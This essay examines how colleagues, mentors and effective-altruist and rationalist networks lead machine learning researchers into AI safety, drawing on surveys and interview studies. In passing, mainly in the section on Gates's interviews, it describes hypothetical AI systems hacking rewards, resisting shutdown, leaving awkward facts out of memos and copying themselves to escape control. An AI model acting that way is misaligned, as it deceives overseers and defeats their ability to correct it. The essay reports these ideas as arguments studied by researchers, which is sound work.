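# How colleagues, mentors and communities influence machine learning researchers' moves into AI safety

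## What it means to be influenced into safety work

AI safety research is technical work that aims to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. Its best-known part is alignment, the effort to make systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Other researchers try to understand what happens inside a model (interpretability), measure whether it can do dangerous things (evaluations), or limit the damage a misbehaving model could do (control). Many safety researchers came from other parts of machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Many of these researchers first heard of the problem from someone they knew, learned the work under a mentor, or joined colleagues already doing it.

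It is much less clear whether researchers moved into safety because of the people they knew. A researcher who moved after a long talk with a friend might have done so anyway a few months later, after reading the same arguments in a paper.

### The field and its edges

Concern about advanced AI came before technical work on its safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more capable than people. Bostrom held that the outcome could be wonderful or catastrophic, and that the stakes were high enough that alignment research had to come first. Yudkowsky argued that any superintelligence built with current methods will escape control and end humanity. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned these concerns into five engineering problems that a machine learning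 researcher could start working on. One was reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. Another was scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system on work that people cannot easily check. *Mind the Gap!* also gives a large role to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the most effective ways of doing good. Part of the movement treats AI risk as a priority.

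Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a very broad definition, under which a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This includes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. The paper also shows that many safety researchers and organisations, who would probably accept this definition, in practice treat the field as being about catastrophic risks from future systems. The choice of definition affects any count of researchers who have entered the field. Someone who leaves image recognition to study algorithmic discrimination has moved into AI safety on the broad definition but not on the narrow one. Technical work against serious harm, especially from very capable systems, is closer to the narrow definition, and most of the evidence on how researchers enter the field concerns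 people closer to that definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a discipline's boundary affects who reads and collaborates with whom, and therefore which social ties form.

The mix of work counted as AI safety has changed a lot. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), interpretability and related attempts to understand models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025, while agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%, and much of that growth followed the spread of chat models. The starting figures are imprecise because shares are unstable for years with fewer than fifty papers. For someone who already trained language models, moving into safety was probably a shorter step in 2025 than in 2020, and some researchers may have found that the field had moved closer to their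 existing work.

A machine learning researcher switches to AI safety when they move most of their working time to it from other topics and the change lasts. Relabelling an old project, writing a single safety paper on the side, or attending a summer programme without continuing in safety does not count. A doctoral student whose first serious project is in safety has hardly any earlier topic to leave, so they have entered the field more than switched into it. Evidence about students is still relevant, because the same kinds of people influence both entering and switching.

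The size of the field limits how many people can have switched into it. A broad count from September 2025 found roughly 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and another 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. An estimate for 2022 was 300 and 100. If both are right, technical safety doubled in three years, growing by about 26% a year. A curve fitted to the 2025 data gives 21% a year, but it counts each organisation's present staff from the day it opened, which overstates the early numbers and so understates growth.

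These numbers are based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and a fair amount of guesswork. They cover only people at known safety organisations, so they may miss a professor who works on safety full time without using the label, and they leave out many Chinese groups. They list 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group, but someone who works there put the figure nearer 18. The count is also more than a year old, and the field has been taking in trainees fast. One estimate from spring 2026 was that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish AI safety research fellowships that year, several times the size of the whole technical field the year before, although fellowships are temporary and not every fellow stays. A headcount also doesn't distinguish someone who left computer vision for safety after ten years from someone who has only ever worked on safety.

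### Five steps, and what a tie does at each

Few researchers move into AI safety in a single step. A researcher has to hear of the problem, take it seriously, try the work, get a position and then stay, and people drop out at every stage. A social tie is a relationship through which one researcher can inform, persuade, help or reward another. How it influences someone depends on the stage that person has reached.

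Influence can begin when a friend mentions over lunch, or forwards a paper arguing, that advanced AI could be catastrophic. This may be the researcher's first contact with the idea. By late 2026 an AI researcher would find it hard to have avoided it, but the reasoning behind it is less well known. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and asked how well they knew certain concepts. A third had either never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard of it. The share was 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same things along the way, such as their own survival. (Field's abstract says only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence at all, which doesn't match the table.) So a colleague can still introduce something new to a researcher who has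 seen all the headlines.

The next step is persuasion, and agreeing that researchers in general should be concerned is only weak evidence of it. In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% of the same respondents agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and 42% that human-beating AI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Only about 9% of respondents were safety researchers, but that figure can't show how many concerned people go on to do the work, because Field had recruited most of those safety researchers through a safety fellowship. The response rate was 10%, and people with an opinion on the subject may have been more likely to answer.

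Employees of the leading AI companies are a more striking example of people expressing concern without changing jobs. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), more than twice the number of people working in technical safety in the 2025 count. The statement warns of a real risk that AI progress could accelerate beyond human understanding or control, and asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories were employees of every kind, including some who already worked on safety, and signing did not require them to change what they worked on.

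A researcher who is fully convinced that AI safety matters can still have no idea how to work on it, and colleagues and mentors can teach them. A mentor can hand over a project of the right size, warn that three groups have already tried the obvious approach, and explain which published results tend to fail to replicate. Little of this is in the papers. Trying the work also lets the researcher find out whether they are any good at it and whether they like it, which they can't learn from arguments.

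A researcher may also want to do safety work but be unable to make a living from it. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Garg, 2026) describes several years of applying for short research posts, sometimes successfully, and then some months of applying in AI safety, "mostly unsuccessfully, so far". That is one person's experience, but many of the field's fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so it is unlikely to be rare. A personal connection can help at this stage by providing a reference, an introduction or early word that a team is about to hire, perhaps without changing the researcher's beliefs. A former colleague who recommends somebody already convinced and skilled has still influenced the switch, and may have decided it.

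Staying depends more on approval. Someone who has left a well-regarded topic for a less settled one will sometimes wonder whether that was a mistake, and it helps if people they respect think it wasn't. Approval matters at the earlier steps too. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over the risk of human extinction. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings before. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that the difference this time was that key staff who still worked at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. An endorsement like that makes the view easier to hold at work, even if it contains no new argument.

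The same influences can keep researchers out of safety work. A supervisor may dismiss the subject, or a department may give safety papers no weight in hiring. These effects are harder to trace because nobody records who did not switch.

### Two office mates

Suppose that Ruth and Anil share an office in a university lab that works on speech recognition. (They are invented.) In March Ruth moves to interpretability. By the following January Anil has joined a group that tests models for dangerous capabilities. It looks as though Ruth influenced Anil, and perhaps she did, but at least four explanations fit:

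1. Persuasion. Ruth gave Anil an argument, he went over it and found it sound.
2. Imitation. Anil thinks highly of Ruth, saw her move and saw it go well for her, and followed without looking much into the reasons.
3. Prior likeness. Both had worried about where AI was heading since before they met, which is partly why they got on and asked to share an office. Each would have moved without the other.
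4. A shared event. Some time that year a new model did something that alarmed them both.

Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, illustrate this puzzle, which statisticians know well, with a question parents ask: if your friend jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? They give six reasons why the answer might be yes, which include the following. Your friend's example may have inspired you. You may have become friends because you both enjoy jumping off bridges, or because you both love roller-coasters and the same taste for thrills leads you to jump off bridges. Or you may both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940 while it is collapsing, when jumping is the sensible thing to do.

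The standard terms apply easily to Ruth and Anil. Social contagion, which includes persuasion and imitation, means that one person's switch makes people tied to them more likely to switch too. Homophily is the tendency of people who are already alike to form ties. It can look just like contagion, because friends who share a disposition often do the same thing, one a little after the other. A common cause is an outside event, such as the release of ChatGPT, that leads connected people to switch at the same time without influencing each other.

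These explanations differ in what would have happened if Ruth had stayed. Shalizi and Thomas point out that stopping your friend from jumping off a bridge helps to stop you from jumping only if there is some contagion between you. Similarly, if Ruth's old project had got its grant renewed and she had never left, Anil would still have moved under homophily or a common cause, but would have been less likely to under contagion. The tie's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the tie. Nobody can rerun the year to observe it, and the statistical methods for estimating it all require strong assumptions or knowing a great deal about both people beforehand.

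Real cases also mix the explanations. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, described a surge of public attention to AI risk in the days after Coxon's post, which the heads of AI companies fed by calling for a slowdown. If two office mates both turned to safety that autumn, the post would be an obvious possible cause of both moves. But the post was itself one researcher's announcement to other people, so this common cause would also be a case of Coxon influencing them. Similar warnings had failed to spread for years, and Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argued that Coxon's spread so far only because earlier incidents and AI breakthroughs that year had made people more receptive.

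The same could be true of Anil. Perhaps a year of worrying news made him ready to listen, Ruth then prompted him to switch, and he would not have switched if either had been missing. In that case, it makes no sense to say that Ruth was responsible for 40% of the switch and the news for 60%. Anyone who claims that some fraction of switching is social has to specify which influences they are imagining removed.

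### Reasons that come from other people

A researcher can pick up an idea by contagion, meaning from other people, and still reason independently about it. Independent reasoning means judging the evidence and arguments on their merits, even when someone else supplied them. If Ruth explains instrumental convergence to Anil and he spends a month looking for a flaw in the argument, finds none and changes his field, then he caught the idea from Ruth and also thought it through. Science mostly works this way, since hardly anyone derives their research interests from scratch.

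Weighing someone's reasons differs from deference, which means adopting a view because someone trusted holds it, without checking the reasons. A researcher can defer to a famous author they have never met. Deference is not always a mistake, because nobody has time to check everything. An interpretability researcher who takes a trusted colleague's word on how fast AI will improve may do better than one who works out a forecast alone over a weekend. Most people probably do some of each. For example, a researcher might test the technical claims, which they are equipped to do, and take the forecasts on trust. When many people defer to one another, their agreement is much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

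Asking researchers which of these they did will not settle it. Few people like to say that they changed career because an admired friend had. Someone who deferred at first may also have learned the arguments properly later, on the job, and by the time they are asked can recite them as well as a person who started from them. Field's survey raises a similar problem, because the respondents least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned. Learning the concepts may make people worry, but people who already worry have more reason to learn them, and a single survey cannot establish which came first.

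Anil can carefully check every argument he hears and still end up with a lopsided view if everyone he eats lunch with passes on arguments from the same side. This is equally true in a lab where nobody takes the risk seriously and in one where everybody does.

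## First contact through effective altruism and the rationalist community

For most of AI safety's short history, if a researcher had friends or colleagues who worried about advanced AI, those people were probably effective altruists or rationalists. The rationalist community is the network around LessWrong, a website where Yudkowsky and others made and debated many of the early claims about AI risk. The two communities overlap heavily. Their members read many of the same books, and many live in the San Francisco Bay Area, London or Oxford.

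### The idea, the moral case and the introduction

Effective altruist and rationalist networks can give a newcomer the idea that advanced AI could be catastrophic, a moral case for spending a career working to prevent this, and introductions to people who can help. One friend may supply all three, but a researcher may be missing only one. For example, someone who has read widely about AI risk but knows nobody in the field needs introductions rather than more reading.

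People mostly encounter AI safety ideas through writing. Yudkowsky set out his views in the Sequences, a long series of essays on LessWrong, and reached a larger audience with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a very long work of fan fiction. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) found readers well outside the forums, including Elon Musk. Often a friend's only role is to recommend something to read.

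The moral case for working on AI safety comes mainly from effective altruism. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the movement treats reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, as a long-term moral priority. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within the movement, bases career advice on this priority. Its staff judge problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, and run a job board of posts they think would help. Shazeda Ahmed, a social scientist who studies the field, recalled on the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that 80,000 Hours at first presented AI safety as a problem that hardly anybody was working on.

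People can encounter EA and accept its values without concluding that they should work on AI safety. In one survey, people active in EA generally rated AI risk as a less promising cause than global health or animal welfare. Researchers also do not need EA's moral theory to worry about AI if they expect it to endanger people alive today.

Introductions depend more on meeting in person. EA holds large conferences (EA Global) and smaller regional ones (EAGx). Few people first hear of EA at these events, but in the 2024 EA Survey, a regular community questionnaire, 31.6% of those who answered a question about valuable new personal connections in the past year had made one at a conference. Some introductions don't require meeting in person. *Fill out this census*, an appeal to everyone interested in reducing AI risk, offers to pass people's details to organisations that are hiring and to individuals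 looking for a co-founder. 80,000 Hours now collects the same information through its own website.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers, especially in EA and rationalist circles, who sometimes live with, date and spend time online with only each other. Housemates can raise the arguments for working on AI safety far more often than a careers adviser can, and they also hear about jobs. The independent researcher Alex Altair told Transformer that hiring somebody familiar is much easier because employers must first vet a stranger, who is "literally a random person from the internet". This is a sensible way to save time, but it puts good researchers outside the network at a disadvantage.

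### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

The most detailed record of how people first encountered these ideas is a six-year-old survey by Open Philanthropy, a major AI safety donor now called Coefficient Giving. In late 2020, two of its staff, Eli Rose and Claire Zabel, surveyed people who did, or might do, work that the funder's longtermist arm considered a priority. Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a central moral concern. Many respondents worked, or planned to work, on AI risk, biosecurity or building up the effective altruism community. Rose wrote in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the survey's purpose was to make better decisions about which recruiting efforts to fund.

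The survey was by invitation only. Open Philanthropy asked well-connected people in each field for names, and Zabel then adjusted the list. Open Philanthropy or its advisers had to consider a candidate's career valuable, and the candidate had to know the EA world, or someone in it, well enough not to find such personal questions strange. As a rough bar, an adviser should have been willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation if that were the only way to keep the candidate from being shut out of the field. Of the 242 people invited, 217 (about 90%) replied. The questionnaire probably took three hours and came with a $200 honorarium.

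The high response rate makes it unlikely that only enthusiasts answered, but it doesn't correct for how people were chosen for the list. The advisers would probably not have known of someone who read *Superintelligence* alone, took up safety research in a quiet department and never met an effective altruist. The sample therefore probably overrepresents people who entered the field through social contacts. As Rose pointed out, it also consists almost entirely of people who succeeded, so it provides very little information about those who started moving into safety research and then left.

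Open Philanthropy asked respondents to describe in free text how they first encountered "EA/EA-adjacent ideas", then sorted the answers by hand. In 79 of the 217 cases (36%), a personal contact played some part. This meant a one-to-one relationship, such as with a friend, partner or relative, and workshops did not count. A narrower "personal contact" label applied only where the other person was central to the experience, and it covered about ten percentage points fewer, or roughly 26%. For example, if a friend mentioned that a respondent would probably like the Harry Potter story, and the respondent read all of it and became a regular LessWrong reader, the friend would count toward the 36% but not the 26%. Rose, who sorted the answers, conceded that this distinction might be inconsistent, and it is hard to apply to a two-paragraph account.

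No more than two respondents named the same person as their introducer, so the result can't be explained by one prolific recruiter. But the friends who introduced them passed on much the same material. Rose lists the writings of Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the moral philosopher Peter Singer among the strongest influences on several measures. Two people introduced by friends who had never met could easily have read these three authors and independently come to similar views.

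The median respondent was 20 at first contact, 27% were 18 or younger, and the median year of first contact was 2015. Very few of them can have been machine learning researchers with an established topic to leave, so Open Philanthropy mostly recorded how students entered a set of fields that included AI safety. The "EA-adjacent ideas" also didn't have to include the idea that AI could be dangerous. Someone whose friend told them about effective charities in 2013 would count as having had a personal contact, even if they first read about AI risk on their own two years later.

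Thirteen respondents (6%) mentioned, unprompted, that they had discovered two parts of the effective altruism and rationalist world separately, such as LessWrong and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and learned only later that the two were connected. Open Philanthropy thought the true share was much higher. For these people, the lack of a friend's introduction might have delayed first contact by some months and changed little else.

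### How the "top factors" were counted

According to the same survey, specific people deserve about 30% of the credit for getting respondents where they were. This figure is easy to misread without knowing how Rose and Zabel arrived at it.

Open Philanthropy first had respondents brainstorm everything since their early teens that had raised their expected positive impact on the world above that of their peers. One prompt was specifically about people they had dealt with directly. Respondents then picked the four most important items (about twenty early testers picked five), which produced 867 listings. Each listing counted as one vote, which Rose usually split if the listing involved two sources. For example, career coaching from 80,000 Hours counted as half a vote for the organisation and half for the coach.

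Only about 38% of the listings matched a specific person, organisation, piece of writing, or group or forum. The rest were things like "EA community", medical school or a generally altruistic mindset. The 30% for specific people is a share of that 38%. Specific people made up about 12% of all listings.

Even the 12% figure doesn't measure how far individuals were responsible for a change of field. It may be too low, because answers such as "conversations with EAs" named no one and so weren't credited to any individual. But it could also include people who played no part in a change of field, because respondents were choosing whatever had increased their impact, such as a mentor's excellent advice to someone already working in safety research.

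Respondents' answers also depended on how Open Philanthropy asked the question. Open Philanthropy itself came first or second when they rated a prepared list of 34 influences, but 13th or 15th when they answered without a list. The funder could see who had written each response, and it advised readers to mostly ignore its own ranking. In a subsample of 50, about a fifth of respondents contradicted themselves by naming one organisation, text or group among their top factors and later ranking a different one above it from the list. People seem not to have a fixed account of what shaped them that they can simply report in a questionnaire.

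### Hearing of EA and getting involved in it

The research organisation Rethink Priorities runs the EA Survey, which is open to the whole effective altruism (EA) community. More than 3,500 people took part in 2022. Sleegers and Moss reported in *EA Survey 2022* that 22.6% of respondents had first heard of EA from a personal contact, ahead of 80,000 Hours (13.5%) and of books, articles and blog posts (13.1%). In 2024, personal contacts still came first at 17.9%, followed closely by 80,000 Hours at 15.8%.

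Rethink Priorities also asked which factors had been important for getting involved. In response, 44.0% chose personal contact in 2022 and 45% in 2024, behind 80,000 Hours in both years (58.0% and 59.2%). By comparison, about a fifth of respondents named personal contact as their first source.

Most of the gap between the 17.9% of respondents who first heard of EA through personal contact and the 45% who ticked it as an important factor could come from the form of the questions, though friends may also matter more later on than at the start. Respondents could choose only one place where they had first heard of EA, but they could tick as many important factors as they liked, and in 2024 they ticked 3.7 on average. Personal contact therefore received about 12% of all ticks, which is less than its share of first hearings, while 80,000 Hours got about 16% of both. Measured by share, friends matter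 less after first contact. I would not put much weight on either comparison, because one tick can stand for a single chat or for two years of close friendship.

In 2024, 60.9% of highly engaged EA survey respondents said personal contact was important for getting involved, against 26.5% of the less engaged. Friends may draw people in deeper, or people who are already keen may go to more events and make more friends there. Highly engaged respondents were also somewhat more likely to have first heard of EA from a personal contact (19.9% against 15.6%). This gives some support to the suspicion that, by inviting people its advisers knew, Open Philanthropy raised the share of its own respondents whose accounts involved a friend.

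Friends also reach people whom the websites do not reach. About a quarter of women in the 2024 round first heard of EA from a personal contact, compared with 15.2% of men. Men were two to three times as likely as women to have come through LessWrong or the blog Astral Codex Ten, which is popular with rationalists. LessWrong was the first source for 39.1% of respondents in 2014, but its share has since fallen to single digits.

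These figures depend on who sees the survey invitation. In 2024, 18.5% of respondents reached the survey through 80,000 Hours, and excluding them lowers the share who first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours from 15.8% to 11.5%.

A bigger problem is that all three surveys sampled members of a community, or people its funders and advisers already knew, rather than machine learning researchers who had switched to AI safety. Many EA Survey respondents care mainly about global health and will never train a model. A researcher who moved from computer vision to interpretability after a colleague's talk, and who dislikes effective altruism, is unlikely to appear in any of the three. The figures of 18%, 23% and 36% therefore don't measure the proportion of switchers who first heard of AI risk from someone they knew. The surveys do suggest that even in a community that works hard at recruiting, most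 people did not trace their first contact to a personal relationship.

### Eleven careers

*How to become an AI safety researcher*, published in the early 2020s by Nonlinear, a small organisation in the EA community, is based on interviews with eleven people in AI safety and gives about a paragraph on each person's path. All eleven were at least familiar with EA or rationalism, and most were active in at least one. Most of the paths began with reading. Three people named *Superintelligence* as especially important to their decision, and three named writing by 80,000 Hours.

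Alex Turner's path is the clearest case of a switch. Turner was doing a doctorate in AI on a topic unrelated to safety, read *Superintelligence* in 2017 and was convinced by it. Turner then worked through a lot of mathematics from a safety reading list, began getting to know safety researchers, won an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and changed both research topic and supervisor. The book had led Turner to seek out these researchers. By 2019 Turner's social network was full of them, which could give the false impression that they had drawn Turner into the field.

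Introductions helped Ramana Kumar, who was already persuaded that AI safety mattered, find work in the field. Kumar had been reading LessWrong since about 2008 while doing a doctorate in another part of computer science. A workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation Yudkowsky founded, led to collaborations, and one of those led to a grant. When DeepMind set up a safety team, Kumar was among the candidates it was already considering, and joined in the second round of hiring.

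Sometimes colleagues' indifference to safety pushed people towards it. Ondrej Bajgar worked on machine learning at IBM and attended the big AI conferences for work. There Bajgar grew steadily more worried that the field was moving fast while nobody paid attention to the long-term effects. This is social influence, but a survey question about helpful contacts would not pick it up.

Only one of these accounts presents a friend's suggestion as a turning point. Bastian Stern, who later worked at Open Philanthropy, suggested AI to Dan Hendrycks during Hendrycks's first year of college, and Hendrycks chose it over a career in trading. Short accounts like these may well understate the influence of friends, because a book sounds like a more respectable reason for choosing a career than a conversation does.

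Nonlinear warned that the eleven interviewees were not a random sample and that survivorship bias could matter, since people who tried safety research and gave up are missing. One interviewee, Vael Gates, asked not to be considered a safety researcher. Only about four of the eleven (Turner, Bajgar, William Saunders and Ethan Perez) had clearly worked on other machine learning before safety, so the evidence on switching consists of a handful of paragraphs, which can show which routes exist but not how common they are.

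### A shared culture and its critics

*Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed and four colleagues, 2024) argues that newcomers who meet the idea of AI safety, the moral case for it and their future colleagues in one place may also pick up that place's habits of thought. According to a summary from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, the paper's thesis is that overlapping communities have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. Its members sustain it through web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. The paper describes a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading forum posts about how to make those models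 safe. The student meets people who agree about what matters at each step, without anyone having to be dishonest or badly informed.

Particle physicists also have a shared epistemic culture, so having one is not a fault in itself. The complaint is about how this community's claims get tested and how far they spread. Ahmed told Overthink that researchers post work on web forums without peer review, that others quickly build on it, and that the community's ideas then reached companies, newspapers and governments. In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed described people in EA-branded clothing who said they really liked the community but did not agree with all the ideas. If that is common, people may join before they agree with the ideas, and some may never agree. Ahmed also mentioned computer science professors who bought themselves out of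 teaching with money from the FTX Future Fund, the short-lived grant-maker of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. They treated it as just another grant and did not look into the thinking behind it, which suggests that funding can change what people work on without changing their beliefs.

Most of the interviewees struck Ahmed as very earnest, and not all of them identified as effective altruists. Ahmed told Overthink that many seemed to want somewhere to discuss these things and be taken seriously. A machine learning researcher with private worries about AI could reasonably want the same if colleagues in their department would laugh at those worries.

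Transformer later repeated the charge of insularity. It argued that when funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings, they may mistake groupthink for truth, and a few ideas can set the priorities of a whole field. It gave mechanistic interpretability as an example. Hendrycks, who now directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it partly to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and of grant-makers. Researchers in natural language processing complained that the newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that the light-touch peer review of mainstream AI research also leads to groupthink, and that safety research has too much at stake to copy it. Navaie argues that an independent group should assume every major safety claim is wrong and try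 to disprove it.

The usual defence of EA's dominance in AI safety is that it took up the problem early. Transformer concedes that this is part of the reason, and that a close network is no surprise in a field that worked almost alone for nearly a decade. Outsiders contributed to that isolation. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, recalled that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. People dismissed in this way will naturally build their own forums, find their own donors and hire their friends.

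### How well the charge and the reply hold up

There is decent evidence that AI safety is a separate field. The main result of *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, is that AI safety and AI ethics researchers work mostly within their own fields, with only fragile links between the two. In this respect, at least, AI ethics is insular too.

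The evidence that the community's closeness has made its research worse is weaker. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. But the sample was very small, Navaie coded the papers alone, and there was no comparison group. Navaie also describes independent replication as uncommon in mainstream AI research, so its absence from these papers may reflect the norms of machine learning rather than the community's closeness.

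AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reported that alignment researchers generally did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but wrongly thought that their community did. At least on this important question, the finding counts against the criticism that closeness has turned the field into a monoculture, in which everyone holds the same views and has the same blind spots, because members of a monoculture would presumably know what the others thought. But it should not reassure the field's defenders much, since a newcomer who goes along with what everybody seems to think could be deferring to a consensus that doesn't exist.

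As for the reply, it works well as history. It explains why the early field was small, close and dependent on a few donors, without supposing that anyone wanted it closed. It cannot show that the early group was right, since a group can be first to a question and still get the answer wrong. (The critics face the mirror image of this problem, because people who all live together can perfectly well be correct.)

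Neglect is a weaker excuse for the AI safety community's isolation than it used to be. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" in academia, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023 in a field that had depended on one donor. Ahmed told Overthink that the problem is no longer neglected, so the question is what the community will do with its power. Some of the remaining isolation looks voluntary. Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in ordinary machine learning venues. Transformer reported that one common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

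The field's early donors still fund it. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and it is also the main funder of Transformer, as Transformer disclosed in its article on insularity. But researchers now have more ways into the field. Open Philanthropy's respondents typically encountered these ideas in 2015, when someone who took AI risk seriously had few other people to discuss it with. A machine learning researcher who switches in 2026 may have come through a government institute, a university lab or an employer without ever meeting an effective altruist. The effective altruist and rationalist networks probably account for a much smaller share of first contacts among today's switchers than among the people who built the field.

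## Whether conversations change researchers' minds and their work

A researcher can hear about AI risk from a friend without committing to anything. To change what the researcher works on, the friend first has to make an argument and answer the researcher's objections. The researcher's beliefs may then shift, and their work may or may not follow. Conversation suits this better than reading because a book can't adapt to each reader's objections. But people also agree out of politeness when talking face to face, and this is hard to distinguish from real agreement.

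### Ninety-seven interviews

The fullest record of such conversations comes from early 2022, before ChatGPT. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford and one of Nonlinear's eleven interviewees, interviewed 97 AI researchers over Zoom, usually for 40 to 60 minutes. According to the project's page, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the biggest machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Gates (2022) explained in *Risks from Advanced AI (June 2022)* that the first email did not mention risks from advanced AI, to avoid biasing the sample. The interviewees were therefore much closer to ordinary machine learning researchers than respondents to the effective altruism surveys, though all of them had agreed to discuss AI with a stranger. PhD students were the largest group,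 and the median age was about 30.

After some general questions, Gates asked whether and when people would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), described roughly as a system able to do any current human job. Gates then presented two arguments, starting with the alignment problem. Suppose a company tells an AI chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or running out of money. Nobody knows how to turn wishes like these into mathematics, so a very capable system may pursue something its designers did not intend, which could be dangerous. The second argument concerned instrumental incentives, the idea behind instrumental convergence. An AI executive with a goal and enough foresight would have a reason to avoid being shut down, even without a survival instinct, because its plans would fail if someone shut it down. It might therefore leave awkward facts out of the memo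 that people read before approving its plans.

Many researchers objected, and Gates often argued back. When some said that people could physically stop the machine, Gates replied that a system that reasons as well as a person might expect this and copy itself elsewhere first. When others said that humans aren't aligned with one another either, Gates answered that most humans have little power and all share the same biology, neither of which has to be true of an AI. Gates conceded more to researchers who said that nobody can predict how future systems will fail until those systems are closer, and thought this was a good reason to wait if AGI is centuries away.

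Of the 97 researchers, 55 accepted the alignment argument at some point, and 55 (not all the same people) accepted the argument about instrumental incentives. Anyone who ever called an argument valid counted as accepting it, and at least 18 of the 55 who accepted the alignment argument also called it invalid at another point in the same conversation. One person did most of the coding, and nobody systematically double-checked it. I read these totals as showing that researchers were split.

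Some researchers seem to have changed their minds during the call. Thirty said at some point that AGI would never happen, but nine of them also estimated when it might. In the four of those nine cases that were checked, the researchers gave the estimate after they had said never. When Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their mind about anything, 24 said yes, but Gates tended not to ask those who seemed unlikely to have done so.

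### Interest in doing the work

Fifty-five researchers told Gates whether they would work on alignment. Thirteen were potentially interested, and three already did such work. Almost all of the thirteen said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who declined tended to say that the problem wasn't theirs, or that they would want to see examples in current systems. Gates said that most interviewees "were not very interested in switching fields". One had already tried long-term safety work and found it depressing without a community of people doing the same.

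Accepting the alignment argument hardly predicted interest in working on alignment. Among those who answered both questions, about a third of the people who accepted the argument were interested or already doing the work, as were about a third of those who did not accept it. This may be partly because Gates, to avoid frustrating people, was less likely to ask sceptics about their interest, and the sceptics Gates did ask were probably the friendlier ones.

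Expectations about AGI predicted interest better. Nobody who ruled AGI out expressed interest, though Gates put the question to only about a quarter of them, and people who thought AGI was further off were less interested. Of those who had already heard of AI safety, 37% were interested or already working on alignment, compared with 10% of those who had not. Academics were somewhat more interested than people in industry. Researchers in natural language processing looked the most interested, but only six of them answered. Interest did not visibly vary with age or citation record, though researchers with stronger citation records and those at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept the arguments. Some of these patterns are probably due to chance, because they come from dozens of comparisons among fewer than a hundred people.

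### Five months later

In late July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees again, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Twelve (15%) said it had caused them to take a new action in their work.

Gates asked whether there had been a lasting effect, but not in which direction, so the first figure doesn't mean that half became more worried. People who had accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect less often (45%) than the rest (60%). Perhaps they had less to learn, or perhaps some of the others came away with a clearer idea of why they disagreed.

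The second figure is also imprecise, because the question was yes-or-no and a new action could mean reading a paper or rebuilding a research programme. The replies don't show that any of the twelve switched to AI safety.

None of the thirteen people who had expressed interest in alignment work reported a new action. All twelve who did report one had either said no to alignment work during the interview or not answered the question. If the interested group had acted at the same rate as those who said no, about three of them would have reported a new action, so chance could explain why none did. Still, a researcher saying "that sounds interesting, I might work on it" is very little evidence of what they will do. Almost all of the twelve had never heard of AI alignment before the interview, which is consistent with the idea that a conversation has the most effect when the subject is new.

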